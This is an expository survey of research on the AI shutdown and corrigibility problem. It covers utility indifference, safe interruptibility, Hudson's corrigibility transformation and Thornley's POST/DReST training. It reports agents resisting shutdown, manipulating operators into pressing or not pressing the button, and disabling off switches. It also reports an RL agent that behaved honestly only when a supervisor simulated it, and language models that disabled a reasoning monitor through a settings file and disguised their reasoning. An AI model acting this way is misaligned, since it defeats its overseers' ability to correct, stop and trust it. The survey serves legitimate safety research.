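The same thing happens with subagents. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent on a building site writes the software that will control the heavy machinery. If it takes even slightly more effort to make the machines halt when somebody presses the button, the agent leaves that feature out, no matter how low a utility U_S assigns to machines that keep running.

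This breaks the fourth of the five requirements, that subagents obey shutdown commands too. The fault is hard to repair because the fifth requirement is that the agent otherwise maximize U_N, and a pure U_N-maximizer would devote no resources to a feature that only matters after the button is pressed. Someone has to decide how much U_N the agent should give up to maintain that feature. Allowing it to give up any amount is a poor answer, since it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead keeps several utility functions separate and ranks them by priority.

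### Managing the news

A stranger failure comes from the phrase "given no press" in the formula. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The agent receives the same amount as compensation when the arm presses the button. It therefore expects 10 from building the arm and would give up any amount of utility less than 5 to do so, although the coin still lands tails half the time.

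Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", after the philosopher David Lewis's criticism of a decision theory that rates actions by what they would indicate about the world. It is compatible with their result about changing the probability of a press, because the arm is attractive for changing which worlds count as having no press.

The coin is harmless, but the same incentive applies in other situations. An agent that can't reach its shutdown button might commit itself to doing damage whenever events turn out worse than expected under U_N, so that the programmers will press the button. If the programmers tend to shut the agent down after outcomes that score very highly under U_N, it has a reason to change that tendency.

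Arbital describes the same fault in a variant that gives the two cases fixed weights, such as 75% for no press and 25% for a press. In its example, an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. It then plans as though the chance of impact had dropped to 25%.

Soares and colleagues suggest counterfactual reasoning as a possible remedy. The agent would consider what would happen if something outside its control kept the button unpressed. The coin would then still land tails half the time, so the arm would bring no benefit. Path-specific objectives develop this idea.

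### When avoiding the button pays

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) tested simpler forms of the compensatory reward in a small game. An AI tries to learn a person's preferences, but there is a 10% chance that its reward function contains a sign error. In half of those cases, the error leads to a loss of 50 unless the AI shuts down. Without a working shutdown, the person loses 2.5 on average from such errors, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the person can't expect a net gain. The AI always obeys a shutdown instruction in one particular state, but it can plan to avoid that state.

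The faulty AI takes the detour if it gets no reward for shutting down. A large fixed reward makes it obey, but a correctly built AI then shuts down as well, and the person gains nothing. Carey next set the reward equal to what the AI would expect from continuing after it reached the button. This works if the detour leaves the AI slightly worse off. If the detour leaves it slightly better off, perhaps because it can put the button's hardware to another use, the AI avoids the button and the person loses again.

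One could instead keep the AI exactly indifferent between shutting down and its best way of avoiding shutdown. But the two options are then tied, and the theory doesn't determine which one the AI will choose. If the person breaks the ties, the AI has to defer to them whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, so there is little point in making it autonomous. Carey leaves this problem unsolved.

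Holtman found the same sensitivity in the toy car factory, where the agent had the compensating reward term and could press or disable the button directly. The agent left the button alone when pressing or disabling it cut that step's production by 1%, but pressed or disabled it when doing so raised production by 1%. Indifference removes the motives that come from the shutdown itself, but not other motives for pressing or disabling the button.

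Holtman proposes making the shutdown button hard to tamper with. For example, an operations center could send the agent regular signed messages that permit it to continue, and the agent would treat their absence as a press of the button. To disable the button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key.

### Holtman's design

The payment in Holtman's own design has the same two parts:

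f_c = V_N − V_S

V_N is the value of continuing to pursue the normal goal from the moment of the button press, and V_S is the value of pursuing the goal that applies after the press. With this term, the factory agent never lobbied, even when a single lobbying action could move the button press by five time steps.

In the model of Soares and colleagues, nothing can alter the agent's utility function, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman also puts the reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent could rewrite it. The agent then has a reason to preserve its instructions for what to do after the button is pressed. The deduction V_S assumes that an agent with the original instructions will take over, so V_S stays the same even if the agent corrupts those instructions. Its successor would then do worse after the press, and the agent's utility would fall.

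Broken equipment is different, because V_S takes the state of the equipment into account. If a machine that is needed after the button press breaks, the agent's prospects and the deduction fall together, just as they did with the broken button. In one simulation, the agent can prevent a shutdown of electric-car production at step 10 by building one car fewer at step 3, but it doesn't do so.

Holtman therefore adds another term, g_c, which penalizes any state where an agent with the post-press goal could earn less than a set minimum. In the simulations, the minimum is 5 and the penalty is 10,000. With g_c, the agent gives up the one car and stops building a second petrol-car line that nobody can switch off. But g_c would not prevent an unstoppable line that makes only petrol engines, because the post-press reward function counts finished cars. For cases like this, Holtman mostly relies on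 capable agents wanting to keep control of their subagents anyway, which he expects they will.

The design can make the agent waste effort. In one run, the agent interrupts production at step 6 to build a better petrol-car line, although the button press at the end of that step means it will never use the line. The world model predicts the press correctly, but the compensation term cancels the prediction's effect on the investment. Everitt and colleagues note that making an agent indifferent to an event is in a sense equivalent to making it act as if the event will not happen.

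An outsider can also bribe the agent to remove its own correcting term. The agent refuses an offer of four petrol cars but accepts six. Adding a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raises the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars, since each car is worth 2. But if the penalty is too high, the agent may devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from giant meteorites, and anyone who threatens to change its reward function can extort cars from it.

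Holtman concludes that the design meets all five requirements, but the support for them is uneven. Formal proofs show that the agent follows its normal goal, including g_c, before a press and adopts the post-press goal after one. These proofs assume that the agent can keep its reward function intact and that neither the rewards nor the physics of the world depend on which reward function it holds. The claim that the agent won't press or disable the button depends on physical safeguards and on a normal goal that gives it no separate reason to do so. The claim about subagents depends partly on the expectation about capable agents. The construction therefore improves on the earlier one but doesn't guarantee corrigibility for every task in every world. Researchers have since proposed other ways of rewriting a goal, as in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), and ways of training indifference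 into an agent.

### What indifference secures for the human

An agent can obey every shutdown request and still do harm if it influences which requests people make. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a property that covers both, which they call shutdown instructability. It has three parts:

- **Obedience:** if the human requests shutdown, the agent and its subagents shut down.
- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue has lower expected utility for them than stopping it.
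- **Caution:** shutting the agent down has an expected utility of at least zero for the human. Without this condition, the agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

An agent with this property provably gives the human an expected utility of at least zero. The definition refers only to behavior and its consequences, so people can test for the property without access to the agent's internals. It does allow some manipulation. For example, an agent that meets the definition might cure cancer while persuading people to give it more computing power.

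Their Proposition 16 states when utility indifference is enough. It makes four assumptions:

1. Any first action that is best for the task, on the supposition that no shutdown request comes, leaves the human vigilant.
2. Any such action also leaves the agent able to obey a request.
3. Whatever the agent does, a request and the absence of a request both have some probability.
4. Whatever the agent does, shutting it down has an expected utility of at least zero.

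If all four hold, and U_S penalizes a failure to shut down heavily enough, the agent is weakly shutdown instructable, meaning it obeys the shutdown requests that the human actually makes, given how it behaves. Full shutdown instructability would also require it to obey a request imposed from outside, in circumstances where this human would never have made one. The difference could matter if the human's habits or preferences changed.

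The first two assumptions matter most. The second rules out cases like the building site, where the agent had already started machines that nobody could stop. The first rules out manipulation that would benefit the agent. Carey and Everitt show what can happen without it, using an example in which the human is equally likely to want a shutdown or not. Manipulating the human raises the agent's expected task reward but may prevent a shutdown request that the human would otherwise have made. The indifferent agent manipulates the human and then follows the instruction it receives. The human's expected utility is −1/4, whereas shutting down would have given 0.

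Indifference also gives the agent no reason to warn people about a danger they have missed. Soares and colleagues' third requirement says that the agent should have no incentive to cause the button to be pressed. Thorstad drops this requirement because it may be good for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

### Whether one utility function can accept every correction

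The correcting term is awkward because the agent has to keep recalculating it. A single fixed utility function over outcomes would be much simpler, but Turner (writing as TurnTrout) argues in *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent* that hardly any such function would make the agent accept every correction. "VNM" refers to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose axioms describe an agent that ranks its options by the expected value of one fixed utility function.

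In the example, an agent has ten time steps to move among three places, A, B and C, and earns a reward that depends on where it ends up. At the start it can disable correction and then go wherever it likes. Otherwise the operators give it a new policy that leads to A. If the reward depends only on the final place, the agent accepts this correction only if A is at least as good as B and C. If the places have different rewards, assigned at random, the probability of this is 1/3, or 1/n with n places. Even then the correction achieves little, because the agent already preferred A.

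Operators want to be able to redirect the agent toward any outcome. To accept correction toward A, B or C alike, it must value all three equally, which leaves it with no goal. A designer could instead make the reward depend on whether the agent accepted correction, with every corrected outcome worth more than every uncorrected one. The agent would then accept any correction. But if the operators had no plans to correct it, it would have a reason to manipulate them into doing so, much as the factory agent lobbied for an earlier button press when the reward after the press was too high.

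The argument assumes a fixed reward that depends on the final state, and operators whose choice of correction doesn't depend on what the agent does. Turner acknowledges that he has shown the result only for this one environment. A commenter on the essay proposed a reward adjustment like Holtman's at the moment of correction, and a low reward for disabling correction. The agent would then have no incentive to disable correction or manipulate the operators. The proof doesn't cover this proposal because the adjustment depends on what happens along the way as well as on the final state. The argument is therefore better read as a reason to use something like a correcting term than as a proof that corrigible planners are impossible.

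Turner replied that manipulation would still be tied for best, so the agent might choose it anyway. In Carey's game, a small gain from avoiding the button was enough to break such a tie.

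## Training an agent to accept correction

Utility indifference edits a utility function that the agent stores. A developer who trains an agent by reinforcement learning has no such function to edit, but controls the signal that adjusts the agent after each step. If that signal does not reflect the reward lost to an interruption, training gives the agent no reason to avoid interruptions.

### Safe interruptibility

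*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) begins with a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. Working outside now yields an average reward of 0.5, so the robot learns to stay in and sort, although its owners still care more about the boxes outside.

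Orseau and Armstrong propose a scheme in which a stop command makes the agent temporarily follow a fixed interruption policy, such as standing still. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions in training, its own choices approach those that would be best if it were never interrupted again.

Some algorithms already have this property. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of Q-values. After each step, they move the entry for the last action toward a target made of the reward r and a value for the next state s′:

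Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over all actions a′

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Q-learning updates its estimates using the highest-valued action in the next state, even if an interruption forces the agent to take a different one. Sarsa uses the forced action, so reward lost to the interruption lowers the estimated value of the step that led to it.

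In a small example from the paper, an agent can earn 0.9 at every step by staying where it is, or earn 1 by moving to a second state, where it keeps earning 1 per step unless an interruption forces it to take an action worth 0. With γ = 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2 if nobody interrupts. If interruptions happen at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75. Q-learning still learns to move, but Sarsa learns to stay, which avoids the only state where the agent can be interrupted.

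A small change repairs Sarsa. When an interruption overrides the agent's policy, the update still draws a′ from that policy. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* treats this change as a corrective reward, equal to the difference between the update under the agent's own policy and the update under the imposed one. This reward is the training counterpart of the correcting term in utility indifference. For Q-learning, it is always zero.

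The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite set of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. If people always interrupted the agent at the same spot, it could not keep trying every action. The stop command therefore has to fail some of the time during training, at a rate that shrinks toward zero. The proof allows, for example, a failure rate of 1/log t at step t, which is still about 7% after a million steps.

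The result also depends on treating the interruption as part of the agent rather than part of the world it learns about. In *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, Rubi Hudson objects that this works only for an agent that doesn't fully understand its own situation. An agent that modeled its operators and their stop command could predict interruptions and plan around them.

### Algorithms that learn to evade interruption

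Orseau and Armstrong attributed the difference between the two algorithms to off-policy learning, in which an agent learns the value of one policy while following another. But *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that the repaired Sarsa also ignores interruptions, even though it learns on-policy. The difference comes from the objective that each algorithm satisfies once it has finished learning. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa compute values as if the agent's chosen actions always took effect. Algorithms that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward take interruptions into account, and learn to avoid them if doing so increases that reward.

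Langlois and Everitt tested this in a gridworld, a small map of tiles, where an agent could disable its own off switch. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa left the switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa disabled it, as did an evolution strategy, which adjusts a policy using only the total reward. In another gridworld, however, the agents that had left the off switch alone drank whisky that made their later moves random, because they ignored this change to their actions just as they ignored interruptions.

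In a third test, a supervisor simulated the agent before letting it do a real task. The reward function contained a flaw, and exploiting it earned the agent 1 more reward than doing the task honestly. If the agent exploited the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent lost 3. The Q-learning agent tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor caught it. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy produced an agent that behaved honestly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. This agent earned more reward than the Q-learning agent, but the Q-learning agent's failure made the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

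Developers mostly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which are a type of policy-search algorithm. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible. If a run gets more reward because the agent evaded an interruption, an algorithm such as REINFORCE makes the evasive actions more likely. Discarding the interrupted runs would not solve this, because the remaining runs would overrepresent behavior that avoids interruption.

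### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's method, which *Corrigibility Transformation* sets out in full, is meant for agents that know they can be stopped. It turns an original goal G into a new goal in four steps:

1. Give the agent a free option to refuse updates. An update is any change of goal, including shutdown, that arrives through a designated channel such as a shutdown button. Each action a now has two versions, a₀, which refuses updates, and a₁, which accepts them.
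2. Predict how much reward the agent would earn under G, now and later, if it took the action and refused updates. This is the Q-value of a₀.
3. Use that prediction as the reward for both versions of the action. Pay it as soon as the agent chooses, before the action has any effect, and set the discount factor to zero so that later rewards don't count.
4. Add a small bonus δ for the version that accepts.

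The new reward is

R_C(s, aᵢ) = Q_G(s, a₀) + δ · [i = 1]

where the bracket equals 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses. If the original goal sometimes favors accepting an update, the larger of the two Q-values replaces Q_G(s, a₀).

Suppose, as in the earlier shutdown example, that finishing a task is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0, and that a shutdown request arrives with probability 0.5. The agent can unplug the receiver for such requests, which subtracts 1 from its total. Let δ be 0.5.

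| Action | Value under the original goal | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Work and refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Work and accept requests | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 10 + 0.5 = 10.5 |
| Unplug and refuse requests | 10 − 1 = 9 | 9 |
| Unplug and accept requests | 10 − 1 = 9 | 9 + 0.5 = 9.5 |

Under the original goal, the agent refuses. If developers removed the option to refuse, it would unplug the receiver, since 9 is more than 5. Under the transformed goal, the agent works and accepts the request. It also has no reason to cause a request, because it gets the bonus whether or not one arrives.

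Free refusal distinguishes this method from utility indifference, which estimated the agent's prospects "given no press" and so gave the agent an incentive to make button presses coincide with bad outcomes. Hudson's prediction depends instead on the agent's own refusal. In the coin example, an agent that built the arm to press the button on tails and then refused the resulting request would still face tails half the time. The prediction would stay at 5, so the agent would gain nothing by building the arm.

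### What the theorem guarantees

Hudson's main theorem (Theorem 1) applies to any basic goal, meaning one that places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. The transformed version of any such goal is corrigible in the sense that the agent's best actions would stay the same if its goal were certain to survive all updates sent through designated channels. The agent therefore never chooses an action because it prevents such an update.

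The theorem also establishes that, until the first update request, an agent with the transformed goal performs as well by the standard of G as an agent that pursues G directly. This part requires the further condition that the same action has the same effects in the world whichever of the two goals the agent holds. The condition could fail if people cooperate more readily with a corrigible agent, which would favor the transformed goal.

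This sense of corrigibility is narrower than that of Soares and colleagues. The agent leaves a broken receiver alone if repairing it would set back its task at all, as it would under utility indifference. If breaking the receiver would speed up the task, the agent breaks it. Hudson notes that the method gives the agent no strict reason to avoid disrupting updates when disruption doesn't set back the task, and advises developers to ensure that it does, at least slightly. Holtman's factory agent was just as sensitive to small gains from disabling its button.

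For subagents, Hudson extends the free refusal to every agent that the first one creates, and to any that those agents create. An update to a subagent then takes effect only if all its active predecessors accept it. The reward is again calculated as if they refuse, so the agent no longer has a reason to avoid building correctable subagents just because people might later correct them. Correctable subagents may still take more resources to build, so the goal also penalizes creating any other kind, by more than the largest difference between two Q-values under the original goal.

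This yields a second theorem of the same form as the first, but the second assumes a known list of actions that create incorrigible agents. Hudson has no general definition of creating an agent, and suggests approximating the list in the short term with actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. In the building-site example from Soares and colleagues, the penalty would make the agent include the halt feature only if somebody had classified machine-control software without that feature as an incorrigible agent.

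### Two gridworld tests

In Hudson's first gridworld, an agent earns a reward of 32 for reaching a target. It must first cross two tiles, each of which shuts it down with probability 0.9 unless it has pressed a button that disables that tile. Only one tile is a designated shutdown channel, and the agent can refuse its signal. Hudson wanted the agent to disable the other tile but accept a shutdown from the designated one. The table gives the results over 64 training runs when both tiles were active.

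| Training | Accepted designated shutdown | Disabled designated tile | Reached target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 6.3% | 10.9% | 87.5% |
| Extra reward of 2 for shutdown | 6.3% | 10.9% | 85.9% |
| Extra reward of 128 for shutdown | 9.4% | 10.9% | 85.9% |
| No option to refuse | 0% | 62.5% | 48.4% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89.1% | 3.1% | 10.9% |

Since the signal came only 90% of the time, the transformed agent accepted nearly every shutdown it could. The transformed agent reached the target in every run when the designated tile was inactive. The agent with no option to refuse mostly learned to disable the tile, as in the unplugging example.

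The comparison with the other rewards is harder to interpret because all five agents first trained on examples of refusing every shutdown, then had 1,024 episodes to learn something else. This agent rarely accepted shutdown, even though shutting down earned 128 and reaching the target earned 32. An agent that had fully learned to maximize its reward would have accepted. So part of the gap reflects how quickly each reward trained the agent to stop refusing.

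The second gridworld tested whether an agent would accept a change of goal. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each piece of fruit, ripe or unripe. Picking supervised unripe fruit triggered an update, with probability 0.9, to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. Over 32 training runs, the transformed agent accepted an update in 95.0% to 98.2% of tests, depending on the amount of fruit. With the ordinary reward, the agent accepted an update in about 5% of tests.

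An agent given an extra reward of 64 for updating did nearly as well where fruit was plentiful, at 96.4%, but fell to 74.4% where it was scarce. That agent also tended to pass up ripe fruit next to it and look for supervised fruit to get the update, which Soares and colleagues' third requirement rules out. The agent with no option to refuse avoided supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, it picked about five pieces each of ripe and unsupervised unripe fruit per test, but only 0.33 pieces of supervised fruit.

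### Predictions, channels and learned goals

In a gridworld, the agent can learn what happens after a refusal by refusing many times. In a larger system, developers would need a learned critic to predict this. Hudson proposes making the critic a second output of the network that chooses the actions, so that both use the same information. MONA, another method that rewards one step at a time, instead relies on a person's judgment of an action's value. Developers who train language models with GRPO would have to add a critic, because GRPO has none.

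Most experience can train this critic, because refusing and accepting lead to the same outcome when no update arrives. But when an update arrives and the agent accepts it, nobody observes what a refusal would have led to. Some refusals therefore have to take effect during training, just as some stop commands have to fail in Orseau and Armstrong's scheme. Hudson conjectures that the rate of such refusals could shrink toward zero, and suggests that operators could repeat an important command until the agent accepts it.

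The agent's predictions must also assume that people would honor a refusal. If the critic predicts that operators will cut the power after a refusal, the agent again has a reason to unplug the receiver or hide from them. Operators who face a dangerous agent have good reason to cut the power. Hudson proposes predicting the reward on the further condition that the refusal succeeds. This restores the formula, but it moves the prediction further from anything the critic has observed.

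The transformation removes the agent's motive to block updates only when they come through designated channels, and the agent in the first gridworld was supposed to disable the other tile. This restriction protects the agent from hijacking by strangers, but it also leaves the agent with a motive to block an operator who improvises, perhaps by pulling a cable that nobody thought to designate. Hudson recommends many overlapping channels, including several buttons, code phrases and a switch that triggers if someone disrupts the others.

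The theorem describes an agent that has the transformed goal, but training may not produce such an agent. A commenter on *Defining corrigible and useful goals* raised this objection and added that trained agents don't end up pursuing reward. Hudson agreed that current models may not be optimizing for anything, but replied that such models also have less reason to resist correction. Whatever the network learns, the transformed reward favors accepting an update at every step and never favors giving something up to avoid one.

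This reply is convincing for situations that resemble training but weaker for new ones, because a network could earn the same reward in more than one way. An agent that pursues the original goal over the long term, but has acquired a habit of accepting updates, would choose the same actions in training as one that cares only about the current step. The two might act differently if they encountered an unfamiliar way to block updates. Hudson considers it reasonable to assume that agents are short-sighted by default and develop long-term goals only if training rewards them. But here the rewarded actions are exactly those that serve a long-term goal, and a pre-trained language model already has the concept of a long-term goal.

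Hudson also names the argument's reliance on causal decision theory as a limitation. The agent must judge actions by what they cause, not by what choosing them would indicate. Hudson expects reinforcement learning to produce such agents by default, but knows of no reliable way to ensure it.

### A test on language models through the prompt

The August 2026 version of *Corrigibility Transformation* adds an experiment with three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Each received 64 programming problems whose tests no honest solution could pass. The prompt instructed the models to cheat and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop their code from running if it detected an intention to cheat. In two of the experiment's three variants, a model could disable the monitor by writing one line to a settings file.

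When the goal was to pass the tests without getting caught, the models disabled the monitor in 73.4% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 32.8% for GPT-OSS-120B, which often refused to take part, to 100% for GLM-5-Turbo. When the prompt described the transformed goal, the average rate fell to 1.0%. Attempts to disguise the reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%, while the rate of cheating stayed around 90%.

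The transformed goal was a sentence telling the model to "act as though you will disable the monitor" but not actually disable it. This includes a direct order to leave the monitor alone, and the experiment did not test that order by itself. The drop in disabling may therefore show little more than that the models followed instructions. The drop in disguised reasoning is more informative because the prompt did not forbid disguise. The models reasoned openly, as they might if they expected no monitor, even though the monitor was still running.

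The experiment used no critic, predicted values or reward, so the training method remains untested on language models. Hudson proposes training on the transformed reward as the next experiment, and expects models to learn the goal more robustly that way than from a prompt.

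## Training an agent not to care when it is shut down

The corrigibility transformation rewards an agent for accepting shutdown. An alternative is to train an agent that has no preference about when it is shut down. Thornley showed in *The shutdown problem* (2024) that an agent with ordinary preferences will almost always care when it is shut down, so this proposal drops a standard assumption about preferences.

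### The shutdown theorem

Thornley considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The choice changes only the probability of a press. It doesn't change what would happen after a press, or what would happen without one. The theorem has six conditions:

1. **Option Set Independence:** the agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
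2. **Backward Induction:** the agent predicts what it would do next after each action, and values the action accordingly.
3. **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** the agent cares about what follows from interfering with the button, but not about the interference itself.
4. **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** moving probability between two prospects that the agent is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
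5. **Transitivity:** if the agent likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, it likes x at least as much as z.
6. **Better Chances:** the agent prefers one prospect to another exactly when it prefers a higher probability of the first.

If all six conditions hold, an agent that prefers what happens when the button isn't pressed always tries to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers what happens when it is pressed always tries to cause one. Backward Induction implies that each action amounts to a gamble between the same two prospects, and Better Chances implies that the agent picks the action that makes its preferred prospect most likely. Soares and colleagues had proved a similar result for expected-utility maximizers, but this theorem doesn't assume a utility function. It doesn't show that today's AI systems meet its conditions.

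The theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference between the two prospects. Such cases are rare if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two prospects it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If it is exactly indifferent, the slightest improvement to either prospect settles the choice. In Thornley's example, an agent can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and for a given length it prefers more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them. For instance, if it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 3 facts in a long run to 3 in a short one. It therefore prefers one length of run in at least 30 pairs, which gives it a reason to interfere with the button.

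As in Holtman's car factory, the incentive to influence the shutdown button disappears only at an exact setting. Designers also can't count on the effort of interfering to deter an agent. Another of Thornley's theorems shows that any agent with complete preferences and a little patience will sometimes give up something now to influence the button later, and that more patient agents will give up more.

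### Why Thornley gives up complete preferences

Designers can be sure that an agent will leave the button alone only if it violates at least one of the conditions. Thornley looks for one that a useful agent could violate. An agent that violated Backward Induction wouldn't think even one step ahead, and one that violated Better Chances would act senselessly under uncertainty. Utility indifference violates Option Set Independence, but it has the faults that Soares and colleagues found.

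Designers could also train the agent to dislike interfering with the shutdown button. Thornley doubts that they could make this aversion strong and general enough, because what counts as interference is complicated and depends on what people want. For example, the agent would have to learn that it may avoid shutdown by doing good work but not by manipulating its user.

That leaves completeness. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is one whole run of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. POST has two parts:

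- The agent has a preference between many pairs of runs of the same length.
- The agent lacks a preference between every pair of runs of different lengths.

Thornley says an agent prefers x to y if it would always choose x over y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. A customer in an ice cream shop might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No utility function can represent these choices, because pistachio would need the same score as both mint flavors, which need different scores from each other. In the fact-finding example, a POST agent would choose at random in all 36 pairs, and would still do so if a million facts were added to the longer run.

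An agent with incomplete preferences might not keep them incomplete. Someone could offer it a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free, and it might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can also protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it.

### From POST to Neutrality

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between run lengths need not choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because in deployment no action guarantees a particular run length. Shutdown might come at any step whatever the agent does, so a competent agent gives every length some probability under every action. Early shutdown might be 1% likely if the agent resists and 99% likely if it allows shutdown, but both actions are lotteries over the same set of lengths, and POST allows preferences between such lotteries.

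The argument then has three steps. First, with three further conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to meet, POST extends from runs to lotteries, so the agent has no preference between lotteries that share no run length. Next comes a condition called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. If a shop gives away ice cream by spinning a wheel, and a customer has no preference among the flavors, the customer won't bribe the server to bias the wheel. Together these imply Neutrality, which concerns two lotteries X and Y that cover the same run lengths:

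*If the agent likes X at least as much as Y given every length, and prefers X given at least one length, it always chooses X.*

To see why, split each lottery into parts by run length. The agent has no preference among the parts of X. Y may spread its probability over the lengths differently, but some of its parts are worse than the parts of X with the same length, and none are better. Choosing Y would therefore be like bribing the server. A neutral agent never accepts worse results at some run lengths just to make one length more likely than another.

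Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips and its operators want to shut it down:

| | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Probability that it is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the rows separately for each run length, finds that allowing shutdown is better in both columns, and allows it. It does so even though its goal is still badly wrong, which is the case Thornley most wants to cover.

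The argument works only if resisting shutdown leaves the agent less able to pursue its goal. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, since resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used on that goal. One exception is an agent that happens to block the shutdown button by building its paperclip factory on top of it, so Thornley recommends having several independent ways to shut the agent down.

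Neutrality does less to constrain the subagents an agent builds. A neutral agent might build subagents that resist shutdown if they are useful enough. Thornley expects it mostly to copy itself, which would produce neutral subagents, and not to spend extra resources hiding its actions. This is a prediction about what takes the agent the fewest resources, so it falls short of Soares and colleagues' fourth requirement. Neutrality also means that the agent won't spend resources to repair a broken shutdown button if the repair only makes early shutdown more likely.

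Neutral agents can also manage the news, as agents with utility indifference do. A neutral agent might build a robot in advance that blocks shutdown only if good news arrives, because the long runs would then contain more of the good outcomes. Thornley again relies on cost to deter this. In one example, the agent would build the robot if it were free but not if it cost $1.

### The DReST reward

POST is a condition on behavior, so developers can train for it without reading or editing an objective inside the agent. The method is a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, use it to train agents that collect coins in gridworlds. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown, so the agent can choose a short run or a long one. It goes through the same grid many times in a row, and the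 reward for collecting a coin in run number i is

r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

- **c** is the value of the coin.
- **m** is the greatest total value of coins that the agent could collect in a run of the length it has chosen. Dividing by m means that a perfect short run earns as much as a perfect long one.
- **λ** is a constant between 0 and 1.
- **a** is the number of earlier runs in the series that had this same length.
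- **k** is the number of lengths available, so (i − 1)/k is how often each length would have come up so far if the agent had spread its choices evenly.

If the agent has chosen a length more often than it would if it chose all lengths equally often, the exponent is positive and the reward shrinks. If it has chosen that length less often, the exponent is negative and the reward grows.

Take a series of two runs with two lengths available, λ = 0.9, and an agent that always collects every coin it can, so that c/m adds up to 1 in each run. The first run earns 1. The second earns 0.9^0.5 ≈ 0.949 if it has the same length as the first and 0.9^(−0.5) ≈ 1.054 if it has the other length. The agent can't remember the first run, so all it can do is choose the long run with some fixed probability p:

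| p | Chance that both runs have the same length | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.949 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 1.982 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.001 |

An agent that can't remember earlier runs does best by choosing a length at random, with equal probability for each. If it could remember them, it would switch lengths every time and earn 2.054, so the training has to hide earlier runs from it. Leaving coins behind lowers the reward whatever the length. Thornley and several coauthors had proved more generally that any policy with the highest expected DReST reward chooses evenly among the available lengths and does as well as possible within each.

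Language models suit this setup fairly well. Algorithms such as GRPO already sample a group of responses to each prompt, and each response is generated without access to the others. Developers would need to give the agent clear ways to affect the length of its run, such as requesting more time. They would also need at least a rough estimate of m.

### Results for gridworld agents and language models

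Cullen and colleagues measure two things. The neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of run length:

−Σ Pr(length) · log₂ Pr(length)

With two lengths, this is 1 for an even random choice, 0.72 for an 80–20 split, and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. The usefulness score is the fraction of coins the agent collects out of those available in a run of the length it chose.

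Cullen and colleagues trained gridworld agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on grids the agents hadn't seen. The DReST agents had neutrality scores of 0.75 (PPO) and 0.77 (A2C), while agents trained with an ordinary reward for coins scored 0. The DReST agents also had higher usefulness scores, 0.74 with both algorithms, compared with 0.67 (PPO) and 0.64 (A2C) for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so the researchers suggest that random choice kept the DReST agents from overfitting.

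Cullen and colleagues later found that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of the first language-model results, from April 2026. They reran the experiments with larger models, shuffling the options and having the models reason briefly before answering, and reported the new results in October.

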